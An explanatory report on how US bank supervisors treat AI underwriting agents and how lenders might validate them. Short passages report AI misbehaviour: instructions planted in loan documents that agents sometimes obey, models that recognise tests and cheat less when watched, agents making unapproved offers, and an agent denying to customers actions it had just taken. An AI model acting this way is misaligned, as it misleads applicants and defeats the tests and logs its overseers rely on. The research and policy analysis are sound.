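The split also favors the less predictable design, because the agencies recommend fewer checks for it. If the bank removed the scoring model and let the agent estimate default risk itself, less of the guidance would apply, even though the agent's estimate would be much harder to check. A bank is unlikely to do this just to avoid guidance that its supervisor won't enforce.

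When a bank uses a vendor's model, the agencies recommend that it learn how the model was designed and what data was used to build it, compare the model's results with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it. They accept that the vendor may withhold its code and data. This guidance would apply to a scoring model that the photographer's bank bought, but not to the rented language model that runs the bank's agent.

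Separate guidance on vendors fills some of that gap. The three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration have proposed a new version, with comments due by December 16, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The proposal sets out broad, non-binding principles and will replace the three bank agencies' existing vendor guidance once it is final.

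### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's November 2026 examiner framework covers AI in ordinary banking business. The OCC describes the framework as "more applicable" to generative and agentic systems, because the April 2026 guidance covers other AI but leaves those systems out.

The OCC calls AI "super intelligence", a term from Executive Order 14434, which appeared in the Federal Register on October 2, 2026. The term covers everything that federal law already called artificial intelligence, along with the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology, so a system doesn't have to be smarter than a person to qualify. The OCC cites the order and says it supports "reasonable adoption" of the technology by banks. It also discloses that it used AI to help prepare the framework and that a human reviewed the result.

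The framework has 16 components grouped under six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. At the photographer's bank, an examiner might start with purpose and ask which records the agent may open and whether it may decline anyone. Under risk, the examiner would ask what happens when the agent picks the wrong income figure, and under control, what would stop it from doing something like contacting the photographer's clients. Oversight covers who watches the agent and who answers for its mistakes, and resilience covers how the bank would carry on if the vendor's model failed. For assurance, the bank would need evidence that all these controls work, such as test results and logs.

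The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the framework's components. Before launching an agent, and again after any material change, the bank may write down what the agent is and isn't for, who may start it, what data it may use and when a person has to step in. The summary usually uses "may" because the OCC is describing options rather than duties.

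#### How the framework ranks uses of AI

The OCC suggests ranking each use by the potential consequences of failure, the "transfer of agency" and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. Transfer of agency presumably means how much power to act the bank has given the system. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions might be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

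Morrison Foerster lists further factors, including whether an action can be reversed, how sensitive the data are, how well the bank can explain the result, and what the system has permission to do. An agent that declines loans would rank high on most of them because it affects a customer directly, reads her bank statements and acts without approval. Whether a denial can be reversed is less clear. The bank can reopen her file if it discovers the mistake, but by then she may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate or postponed the wedding.

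TD's agent, which writes a memo for a human underwriter, would rank lower on the framework's scale. The framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an output before anyone uses it, from a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can intervene. A bank could therefore lower its agent's ranking by adding a reviewer, but the lower ranking is reasonable only if the reviewer catches mistakes.

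#### Model risk, compliance and explanations

The OCC's April model guidance left out agents. In November the OCC said some model risk principles "may be instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring them, according to Morrison Foerster's summary. A bank may adjust how often it tests an agent and how independent the testers are, taking into account the possible consequences, outputs that vary between runs, and vendors that keep updating their models. An OCC examiner can therefore ask a bank how it validates an agent, but has no agreed standard for judging the answer.

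The OCC holds that using AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, but acknowledges that a system's complexity, opacity and speed may make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a violation. The framework treats poor explainability as one factor that raises the risk of a use. Regulation B is stricter, since a lender that can't give a rejected applicant its actual reasons violates the rule, however high it ranked the risk. A bank that relied on the framework alone could document the risk and still violate Regulation B.

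The OCC says its framework for bank examiners sets no expectations for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the agency doesn't even expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners shouldn't treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks needn't set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept, though Morrison Foerster notes that a board may set one. Better Markets considers the framework inconsistent on this point.

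### What examiners were asking by mid-2026

Examiners had begun asking about AI months before the framework appeared. In June, Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks during routine examinations where they used AI in higher-risk areas, including lending. The article is based on three unnamed sources, one of whom said the subject came up in every examination. The OCC didn't respond to Reuters, and the Federal Reserve declined to comment.

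The questions covered vendors and their subcontractors, client data, human oversight, plans for failures, and "kill switches" that shut a system down. The sources said supervisors mainly wanted to understand what banks were doing and were not yet being prescriptive.

If the photographer's bank uses a kill switch to shut down its agent while 3,000 applications are in progress, Regulation B's 30-day deadlines still apply. The bank needs people or older software to finish those applications, and they need logs of what the agent has already requested from each applicant.

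*Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) reports that supervisors also want to know whether AI tools can access data they aren't supposed to. Peter Idziak, a lawyer who advises mortgage companies, told Sexton's publication that AI tools create records examiners never had before, such as a transcript of every call. He wouldn't be surprised if a regulator used its own AI to search those transcripts for prohibited conduct. That gives lenders a reason to keep fewer records, but they must still keep for 25 months whatever they used to evaluate an application. Idziak advises companies to hold AI agents to the same standard as human employees.

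### The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the promised request

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued the 2026 guidance jointly with the OCC, so they exclude agents from it too. Neither seems to have published its own version of the OCC examiner framework. A state-chartered bank therefore has less information than a national bank on what a federal examiner might ask about its agent, although state supervisors have their own list of questions.

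The Federal Reserve's Bowman said in April that banks were relying on existing risk management frameworks for AI. Sexton reports that she also said regulators should assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future". Her remarks are compatible with her later calls for a lighter touch on low-risk uses, but they don't show what she would want for an agent that declines loans.

The agencies wrote in April that they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request lets regulators collect opinions before they decide whether to act, and it imposes no rules. Reuters in June and the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) in July still described the request as planned. It had apparently not appeared by early December.

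Five agencies already asked jointly in 2021 how financial institutions used and governed AI, according to the CFPB's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*. No general AI rule for banks followed. The answers would be of limited use now because they predate underwriting agents.

*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to take a firmer approach than the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

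### Supervisors in the UK, Singapore and Hong Kong

CRA says international approaches to model and AI risk are increasingly divergent. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2023 statement on model risk defines a model much as the 2011 guidance did, except that the output can be qualitative, so an agent's decision to decline an applicant could count as model output. The regulator also asks banks to consider similar controls for important rule-based calculations, which might include the 40% cap. However, the statement is aimed at banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, which leaves out many smaller lenders.

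In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. The US agencies left both out, giving their novelty as the reason.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority has paid more attention to the customer. In a 2024 circular, it asked banks to keep a person in control of decisions during the early stages of using generative AI with customers, and to let customers opt out or request human review where feasible. The photographer would probably benefit more from this than from the British or Singaporean approach, because she could ask for the review herself instead of relying on a supervisor to find the problem.

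### Whether non-binding guidance still matters

Schroeder (2026) writes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically comply closely with guidance like the OCC examiner framework, even though it isn't legally binding. The history of the 2011 guidance supports this. It was never a rule, but banks built whole departments around it because the examiners who used it also rated the banks and could slow their plans.

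That evidence comes from a period when examiners were willing to criticise banks for weak processes. The August 2026 standards give them less room to do so by putting material financial risks ahead of process. The same rule defines "unsafe or unsound practice", the phrase that the footnote in the 2026 guidance relies on (OCC, 2026). Large banks may still face tougher treatment than small ones for the same conduct, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*.

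A test based on financial risk is poorly suited to an agent that wrongly declines people. The photographer's loan would have earned her bank about $5,400 in interest over four years. A thousand mistaken declines like this one would cost the bank $5.4 million in interest, or about 0.01% of its $50 billion in assets, which an examiner would struggle to call material.

If the letters also gave false reasons, the bank would have violated Regulation B a thousand times, and examiners can still act on violations of law. But the supervisors most interested in the bank's models are mainly concerned with its losses. For a bank of that size, the main examiner for federal consumer law is the CFPB, which has said it is cutting back on enforcement.

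Non-binding guidance probably still affects what large banks document. A bank that expects questions about AI at every examination has good reason to keep a list of its agents, name someone responsible for each and be able to switch them off. It is much harder to tell whether the guidance also affects how thoroughly banks test their agents, because examination findings are confidential. Banks that already have validation teams may keep using them for commercial reasons, since an agent that approves people who don't repay loses money quickly. But a bank could go years without noticing that its agent declines people it should have approved, because declined applications produce no defaults.

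## Whether an agent can be validated

The job of a bank's validation team is "effective challenge". *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) describes this as a critical review of a model by independent people with enough knowledge and influence to change how the bank uses it. The team's standard checks for scoring models rely on fixed inputs, repeatable output, a numerical estimate and an unchanging version, but an underwriting agent may have none of these.

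### The standard checks

Validators start with the design, which supervisors call conceptual soundness. At the photographer's lender, they would list the scoring model's inputs and check that each one moves the score in a sensible direction. If more late payments raised the score, they would first want to know why. With an agent, they can read the instructions, the credit policy and the list of tools, and spot flaws such as a vague phrase like "stable, verified income". But no document describes how the language model weighs a tax return against bank deposits, so validators can check only part of the design.

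Validators next check the data. They compare the recorded incomes in a sample of files with the pay stubs, and check whether the people in the development data resemble current applicants. If income is wrong in 12 of 500 files, the error rate is 2.4%, and the team can estimate how much that shifts the scores. This works because the inputs are the same in every file. An agent may rely on a tax return in one file and a client's letter in the next, so validators can check what it read in a past run but can't list what it will read in future ones.

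Developers hold back some loans when they build a scoring model, and validators use those loans to test whether the model ranks new borrowers as well as the ones it was built on. Validators run each loan once, because a second run would give the same score, and they assume the loan file contains everything the model needs. An agent can give a different answer on a second run, and it can request a document that nobody collected when the application was originally reviewed.

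To compare predicted with actual defaults, a lender needs a numerical estimate. Suppose the scoring model gave 2,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default and another 1,000 a 7% chance, which predicts 40 defaults in the first group and 70 in the second. If the lender later counts 73 and 37, the total is right, but the default rate is about 3.7% in both groups, so the model hasn't separated good risks from bad ones. An agent that only approves or declines makes no prediction to compare. The lender could tell it to write down a probability with each decision, but a language model can produce such a number without using it to decide.

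Agents do better on the benchmark check, in which validators build a simpler alternative and investigate the cases where the two disagree. The lender could compare its agent with ordinary software that extracts an income figure, applies a fixed rule and calls the scoring model. This would be a fairer comparison than one with the old manual process. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, which is about agents that assist validators, warns that a comparison with manual work credits the agent with gains that come from digital records and automatic tests.

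Finally, validators watch for drift. A common measure, the population stability index, compares the share of applicants in each score band today with the share when the developers built the model. The index is the sum, across all bands, of (new share − old share) times the natural logarithm of (new share ÷ old share). If three bands held 50%, 30% and 20% of applicants and now hold 40%, 30% and 30%, the index is 0.022 + 0 + 0.041, or about 0.06. By a common rule of thumb, a bank leaves the model alone below 0.1 and investigates above 0.25. If the model has stayed the same, a higher index points to a change in the applicants. With an agent that runs on a rented model, the model and the applicants can change at once. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a provider's update can make a validation out of date without going through the bank's process for approving changes.

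### How much testing can prove

Suppose an agent takes ten steps on each application and gets each step right 99.5% of the time. If errors are independent, about 95% of runs (0.995 to the tenth power) would have no errors. A lender with 200,000 applications a year would have nearly 9,800 runs containing a mistake, though many of those mistakes wouldn't change the decision. To get 99.5% of runs right, the agent would have to get each step right 99.95% of the time.

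If all ten steps tend to fail on the same difficult files, the share of clean runs could be as high as 99.5%. But the step rates may be too optimistic, because a tester who measures each step separately gives it correct inputs, whereas in a real run step six uses whatever step five produced. An agent that misreads a deposit can do every later step correctly and still wrongly decline the applicant.

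Testing whole runs avoids that problem. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent runs is (1 − p) to the power of 3,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so a lender that sees no failures can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. A single failure would raise the limit to about 0.16%. Even with no failures in the test, a lender with 200,000 applications a year could still have up to 200 failures annually, and it can know that no test run failed only if somebody has checked all 3,000 carefully.

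The 3,000 runs must be independent. If the lender runs 100 files 30 times each, and whether the agent fails depends mostly on the file, it has effectively tested about 100 cases. No failures in 100 cases would only support an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate.

The evidence suggests that failures do cluster in this way. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on loan officers' questions about mortgage applicants' bank statements, with more than one set of documents for each question. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 10.7 times as likely to get a question wrong with the second set of documents if it had got it wrong with the first as it was if it had got it right. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of runs. It succeeded in all 20 runs on 46.9% of tasks, which would almost never have happened on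 any task if all of them had been equally hard.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found a similar pattern across different examples of the same kind of office task, which is closer to a lender's situation. An agent with a 78.7% success rate succeeded on all ten examples for 40.6% of task types, compared with the 9% expected if its success rate were the same for every type. Because failures cluster, a lender that identifies the kind of file its agent gets wrong can send those files to a person. But the lender has to identify that kind of file first, and thousands of runs on ordinary salaried applicants won't show how the agent treats freelancers.

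A vendor update can invalidate both the 95% and the 0.1% figures. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) tested four releases of Claude Opus, which came out over 185 days, on the same 32 financial cases, including credit applications. The second release matched the first one's usual decision every time. The third and fourth each matched it on 29 of the 32 cases (90.6%), and every changed decision was more cautious. These two releases departed from the first on different cases, so the approval rate could stay the same after an update while different applicants get approved. The more cautious decisions may be better, but the lender would have to repeat its 3,000 runs to find out.

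### Whether an agent repeats its decisions

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes outcome consistency, whether an agent succeeds or fails in the same way each time, from trajectory consistency, whether it takes similar steps each time. The two can differ a lot. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) analysed 2,957 runs of agents on invented compliance alerts and data errors. Depending on the model and task, an agent made the same decision in every run for 64% to 100% of cases, but it called the same tools in the same order for as few as 20%.

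These percentages depend on the number of runs. Khatchadourian gives the example of a system that returns its usual answer 90% of the time. Three runs of that system would all match in 73% of cases, but eight runs would in only 43%. The study ran some models three times per case and others eight, so its figures aren't a fair ranking of the models. Newer versions have since replaced most of those models.

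Larger models don't necessarily give more repeatable answers. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) found that two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave identical answers on financial tasks when random word selection was off, while a 120-billion-parameter model was only 12.5% consistent. More recent results are much better, at least on tidy cases. In one of Han's tests, Claude Opus 5 departed from its usual decision in only 1 of 960 runs. In that run, it referred a clear credit approval because of a single late payment, a reason a reviewer could easily have found acceptable.

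Judgments about long documents may be harder to reproduce. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) describes five runs of the same prompt on the same day with Claude Opus 5.5. Two runs reached opposite conclusions because they relied on different studies in the same document, and in the other three the model answered that it couldn't tell. The case was picked as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But an underwriting agent faces much the same choice when it has to decide whether to rely on a tax return or six months of deposits.

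Many researchers would have the agent extract facts and let a fixed rule decide. *MetaPermit* (2026) measured how much this improves consistency by running 50 data access requests 20 times each. When a language model decided directly, 32% of requests got the same verdict in all 20 runs. When the model only described the request and a fixed policy decided, 42% did. The model's descriptions were identical across runs for just 6% of requests, so the policy removed some of the variation, but most requests still got varying verdicts.

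A lender shouldn't treat consistency as a goal in itself, since an agent that declined everyone would be perfectly consistent. Han saw a mild version of this problem when he added agents to a chain built on a small model. Repeatability fell and then recovered, but by 40 agents the system was escalating all eight of its money-laundering cases, including ones that a single agent had cleared.

### How well agents do the work

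The best models in MortarBench did well on yes-or-no questions, with Gemini 3.1 Pro answering 97.0% correctly. They did worse when they had to list transactions, such as all the large deposits in a statement. On those questions Gemini's F1 score, which penalises both missing and wrongly included items, was 72.2%. Its overall score was 80.8%. Toles and colleagues found that the models included far too many transactions but rarely missed one. An underwriting agent that counted a one-off payment as a regular debt would overstate the applicant's debt-to-income ratio.

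Insurance underwriters face a similar task. Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments*, built a simulated insurer with written guidelines, several versions of the same reference table and a user who gave information only when asked. Thirteen models got between 30% and about 90% of 300 tasks right, and success fell by up to 20% when they had to get the same task right repeatedly. In one task, two small OpenAI models recommended insurance products that the fictional company didn't sell in 58% to 66% of cases. The models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

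Current models still have trouble with ordinary office work. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), the best agent, based on GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 68.2% of tasks in a single run. Of the tasks it tried three times, it solved 84.0% at least once but only 50.0% every time. In half of the tasks with mixed results, the agent did something it was required not to do in at least one failed run, such as making an offer nobody had approved. A lender would care more about such an action than about an unfinished task.

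The closest thing to a validation exercise for a bank is an experiment in *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026), whose author works at a Turkish bank. Huyut tested four open models on 156 cases at a simulated retail bank, with rules based on EU law. He varied the harness, the program around the language model that controls what the model sees, which tools it can call and who checks its actions. One model was the most compliant of the four with one harness and the least compliant with another, and its share of correct cases fell from 93.6% to 82.1%. The exact ranking is uncertain because the intervals for models ranked next to each other overlap. But a lender that tests a language model in one program and launches it in another hasn't tested the agent it launches.

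### What could replace the missing checks

The nearest substitute for testing on unseen loans is to replay past applications through the new agent. OpenAI has tried this with chat. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had an unreleased model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, then used the results to forecast how often it would misbehave after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. In the worst case for GPT-5.4, one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as forecast. If a lender forecast 200 failures a year and was too low by a factor of five, the real number would be 1,000.

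Most of the largest errors in that study came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and such differences are more likely when an agent uses tools. Khatchadourian notes that a stored list of tool responses isn't enough if the agent makes a new request. The lender therefore needs a rule for requests that the old file doesn't cover. Replay can reveal misread documents and misapplied policies, but it can't test anything that depends on a live applicant's answer.

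To test the photographer's letter, a lender could run the same file many times and see whether the agent's results vary. This can't reveal an error that the agent makes every time, and Toles and colleagues concluded that the overwhelming majority of the errors they saw were of that kind.

Checks on the whole sequence of actions catch problems that are not visible in the final decision. A lender could have software confirm that the agent called the scoring model before declining anyone, and that the income figure in the letter matches a document in the file. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, an agent reached the same decision in three runs but alerted a person in only one. These checks have to use the action log, because what the agent tells the customer can be false. In an exploratory analysis, Huyut found that in 26% of violations the agent denied to the customer that it had taken an action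 it had just taken. Such checks miss poor judgement when the agent takes the right steps in the right order, which is arguably what went wrong in the photographer's case.

Limits on an agent's tools and permissions cap the damage it can do, but they don't detect anything. The lender could prevent its agent from sending a refusal, contacting anyone except the applicant or editing the credit report. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that analysts generally can't list an agent's dangerous scenarios in advance. A limit still works in a scenario nobody thought of, but it doesn't prevent a bad decision that the agent has permission to make.

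Version pinning means contracting for one dated release of the language model and refusing updates. This keeps test results relevant for longer, but only until the vendor retires the release. Pinning also doesn't make the agent fully repeatable. Han pinned a hosted Claude model to a dated release and switched off random selection, but one decision in 320 runs was different. Anthropic no longer lets users switch off random selection for Claude Opus 5. With a small open model on Han's own computer, decisions were repeatable in all 320 runs, so a lender that wants this much control may have to run the model itself.

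A lender can also run the agent alongside human underwriters without letting it affect anyone. If they disagree on 120 of 2,000 applications, a senior underwriter can study those 120. This tests the agent on current applicants, including kinds of files no tester would have invented. But the lender can't send the agent's questions to applicants without affecting them, so the agent sees only the documents that the human underwriter requests. The comparison also misses cases where both make the same mistake.

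After launch, the lender can monitor approval rates, document requests, withdrawals and complaints. It can also run a fixed set of test files every night to detect changes to the agent that it wasn't told about. If an update alters 1% of decisions, a set of 200 representative files has about an 87% chance of including at least one that changes. To avoid false alarms, the lender must know how much the results vary on a normal night.

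Loan outcomes arrive much later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the default rate among approved borrowers from 6% to 8%, a lender needs about 950 loans, and it may have to wait a year or more for enough of them to default. Han's four releases came out in about six months, so a vendor could replace the model twice before the lender knew how the first version's loans had turned out. The lender never learns whether the applicants the agent declined would have repaid.

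### Text hidden in applicants' documents

A language model reads its instructions and the applicant's documents as one stream of text. Someone can therefore put instructions to the model in a document, hoping the agent will follow them. A person looking at the page might not notice them.

No published figures seem to cover how often agents obey instructions planted in loan applications. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that bargain on a user's behalf, reports that one small open model obeyed planted instructions in 19% to 22% of tests and another in 46% to 57%. Lenders would probably use stronger models with some protection, so these rates show that agents can obey such instructions but not how often they would in lending.

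Ordinary sampling does little to show whether applicants can manipulate the agent. Three thousand honest files contain no attacks, and a success rate measured against last year's attacks may not hold against people who have learned from them. The lender needs testers who try to fool the agent. It should also check important figures against sources the applicant can't edit, such as the credit bureau's own data.

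### Models that recognise a test

Validators assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. A scorecard cannot distinguish the two, but a language model often can. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that, in testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. The clearest recent sign of an effect comes from a quick experiment on a forum, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task on which it could cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same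 line barely affected the previous version. The experiment covered a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company does not report the direction or size of the effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

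OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the other when it was wrong.

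None of this work involves loans, but it suggests that a lender can't correct for the effect just by subtracting a few points from its test results. An agent that guesses a file is a fair lending test might handle it with unusual care. The most practical remedy is to test with real applications. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of recognizing a test about as often in their simulated conversations, which began with real ones, as in live traffic, and far less often than in traditional tests.

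### Validating an agent the way a bank supervises people

A bank trains a new loan officer, lets her approve small loans first, has a senior colleague review some of her files, and gives her more authority as she proves reliable. A lender could supervise an agent in the same way, and it would learn more, because it can rerun files, read a log of every step and test the agent on thousands of old applications before using it with customers. If banks may rely on loan officers without ever measuring their error rates, it seems odd to forbid an agent that they have tested this way.

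Sampling works well for finding common mistakes. If 5% of an agent's decisions are wrong, a random sample of 300 will contain about 15 mistakes.

An agent is hard to validate when it makes the same mistake every time, but only on a rare type of application. Suppose it misjudges self-employed applicants who have recently changed their business name, and they make up 0.5% of applications. A sample of 300 has a 22% chance of including none of them. If it includes one, the reviewer may take the error for an isolated lapse. A lender with 200,000 applications a year would misjudge 1,000 people. If the lender used 100 loan officers instead, only a few of them might make this mistake, and an applicant could do better with a different officer or at a different bank. If many lenders use the same language model, the applicant may get the same answer from all of them.

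Adding another AI system as a checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. In Huyut's simulated bank, a second copy of the same model reviewed each action and reduced violations from 9.6% to 6.4%. But on the rules for cancelling a loan within 14 days, 66.7% of cases were correct with or without the reviewer, plausibly because both copies miscounted the days. Models from different companies can share errors too. Toles and colleagues asked models from Google, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Anthropic which deposits could have come from abroad. All of them picked out senders with Arabic, Hindi or Chinese names every time, although only the names suggested a foreign origin.

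Defenders of agents rightly point out that scoring models also repeat their errors across every application, and that banks have validated those models for decades. A shared error is also easier to correct than the habits of 100 people, and the lender can use good logs to find everyone it affected. But when an agent reads free text, validators have to guess where to look for groups it assesses inaccurately, whereas they can search a scoring model systematically because it has a fixed list of inputs.

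How far the comparison with people holds depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If it only fills in an income field and cites the document it used, validation is close to ordinary, because validators can check thousands of fields against the documents and a fixed rule can make the lending decision. If the agent chooses its own evidence and declines applicants by itself, sampling and review can estimate the overall error rate of one version, but nobody has shown that these methods reliably find its blind spots. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adds that the industry has no shared way of describing or validating agents' reliability.

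### A trial of the validation itself

A lender could test whether validation works by having the validators write down, before launch, the error rate they expect for each kind of applicant. Then, with the agent's version unchanged, experienced underwriters who hadn't seen its decisions would rework a random sample of live applications, including declined ones. A sample of about 800 files would give an 80% chance of detecting that the true error rate was 2% when the validators had forecast 1%. At an hour per file, the review would take one person roughly five months. The underwriters would need to agree beforehand on what counts as an error, because the photographer's case has two defensible answers.

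The lender should also plant a few consistent errors in a test copy of the agent and see whether reviewers find them in their usual samples. If several lenders' forecasts were accurate, including after a vendor update, and reviewers found most of the planted errors, the case for supervising agents like people would be much stronger. If the forecasts were wrong mainly for unusual applicants, lenders would have good reason to keep agents from handling those applications.

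## Whether human review makes the decision accountable

When testing can't rule out mistakes, lenders usually promise that a person will check the agent's work. That helps an applicant only if the person has the time, information and authority to change a wrong decision. US federal law mostly determines who is liable and lets lenders decide whether anyone reviews a decision. European law gives applicants a right to human intervention, and Colorado will give them a similar right starting January 1, 2027.

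### Who answers for an agent's decision

An AI agent can't be liable because it isn't a legal person. Under Regulation B the creditor is liable, and "creditor" covers everyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* extends the term to an investor that never deals with the applicant but influences the decision by indicating whether it will buy the loan.

A lender can pay a vendor to run the agent and draft the letters, but the lender must still comply with Regulation B, which has no exception for other companies' software. The CFPB also holds each creditor responsible for validating its scoring system on its own data, so a vendor's certificate isn't enough for a lender that wants its system to count as statistically sound. The commentary has one small exception, for applications that reach lenders through a third party such as a broker. If the third party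 makes a mistake in the notice, the lender isn't liable as long as it gave the third party accurate information on time and had reasonable procedures to prevent such errors. This exception wouldn't cover false reasons that came from the lender's own agent.

A lender can use a contract to shift the cost of damages to its vendor, but the lender keeps its legal duty. Even if the vendor promised to cover any damages, the photographer could still sue her lender.

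She might also be able to sue the vendor if it took part in her credit decision. A company that hosts the agent, writes its instructions and decides what "stable, verified income" means arguably does, while one that only licenses a general-purpose language model does not. In a loosely comparable employment case, *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge let a job applicant proceed against a company whose software screened applications, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. But the employment statutes mention employers' agents, whereas ECOA's definition of a creditor doesn't mention agents.

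When an online platform runs the agent and a partner bank makes the loan, both may be creditors. Regulation B doesn't apportion liability between them, but it protects a creditor from liability for another creditor's violation unless it knew or had reasonable notice of the practice before becoming involved in the transaction. A bank that approved the agent and its income policy would struggle to argue that it had no notice of how the agent treats freelancers. It would have a stronger case if the platform had recently changed the language model without telling it. This protection gives a bank a slight incentive not to examine the agent closely, although its supervisor expects it to.

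### Licensing law for mortgage loan officers

Mortgage lending is the only part of consumer credit in which federal law requires people to qualify for the job. Under the SAFE Act of 2008, states must bar an "individual" from working as a mortgage loan originator without a state licence, according to the regulation that CustomsMobile reproduces. Applicants take courses, pass a test and undergo a background check. Bank employees register instead of getting a licence.

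Software isn't an individual, and Finkelstein (2026) reports in *Wither AI* that the Act doesn't require AI loan officers to hold licences. He adds that other laws and regulators still call for a responsible person. One such law requires mortgage documents to carry the name and identification number of the individual primarily responsible for originating the loan.

According to Chrisman Commentary (2026), collecting names, addresses and contact details is clerical work for human staff, but they need a licence to discuss specific loan programmes with a borrower. An agent that discusses refinancing options with a borrower is therefore doing something an unlicensed employee may not do. Haydn Richards, a mortgage lawyer quoted in Bradley's *Haydn Richards Quoted in National Mortgage News on AI's Role* (2026), expects that a licensed person will have to be "somewhere in the process" and that regulators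 will want borrowers to be able to reach a qualified human.

A licensed person "somewhere in the process" could be far from the lending decision. Licensing law mainly covers taking applications and negotiating terms. A bill summary from the Alaska State Legislature suggests that underwriters need an originator's licence mostly when they work as independent contractors. A lender could therefore have a licensed person supervise the agent's conversations while nobody supervised its refusals. These rules don't apply to the photographer's wedding loan, because it isn't secured by a home.

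### Approving each decision or watching the agent

A person "in the loop" can stop any wrongful refusal before the letter goes out. A person "on the loop" only monitors the agent, so they can prevent further wrongful refusals once a pattern is visible, but by then the early letters have gone out.

However, monitoring can reveal patterns that a reviewer of single files would miss. Someone approving the photographer's file would see that the agent had asked a freelancer for a tax return, which is normal. Only someone comparing hundreds of files would notice that the agent mostly asks this of freelancers who send money abroad.

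Both kinds of oversight depend on what the agent has collected. The reviewer of the photographer's file would recalculate the 46% ratio from the agent's figures, get the same answer and agree with the agent. To disagree, the reviewer would have to go back to the bank statements and check how much of the gap between deposits and profit was cash the photographer had spent. If an applicant gave up after the agent's third request for documents, neither the reviewer nor the monitor would see a decision to question.

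### How much time a reviewer has

Suppose a lender receives 200,000 applications a year, or 800 per working day, and employs ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day on files. They have 4.5 minutes for each application. If the agent declines 40% of applications and the reviewers look only at those, they have about 11 minutes for each.

To check the photographer's file properly, a reviewer would have to read six months of bank statements, a tax return, a credit report and the agent's log, which might take half an hour. At that pace, the lender would need 27 reviewers for the refusals alone and 67 for all applications.

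That may still be worth the money. At $60 an hour, each half-hour check costs $30. If 5% of refusals are wrong and reviewers catch half of those, the lender pays for 40 checks, or $1,200, for every mistake it corrects. The photographer's loan would have brought in about $5,400 in interest, before funding costs and defaults, so checking refusals like hers could pay for itself. Checking refusals of $2,000 loans on the same terms wouldn't. A lender under cost pressure would probably cut the time per file long before it abolished the review.

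### How well reviewers correct an algorithm

The largest relevant experiment, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair. They followed the recommendations in only about 55% of cases, so they weren't simply approving whatever they saw, but they were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Using the fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality.

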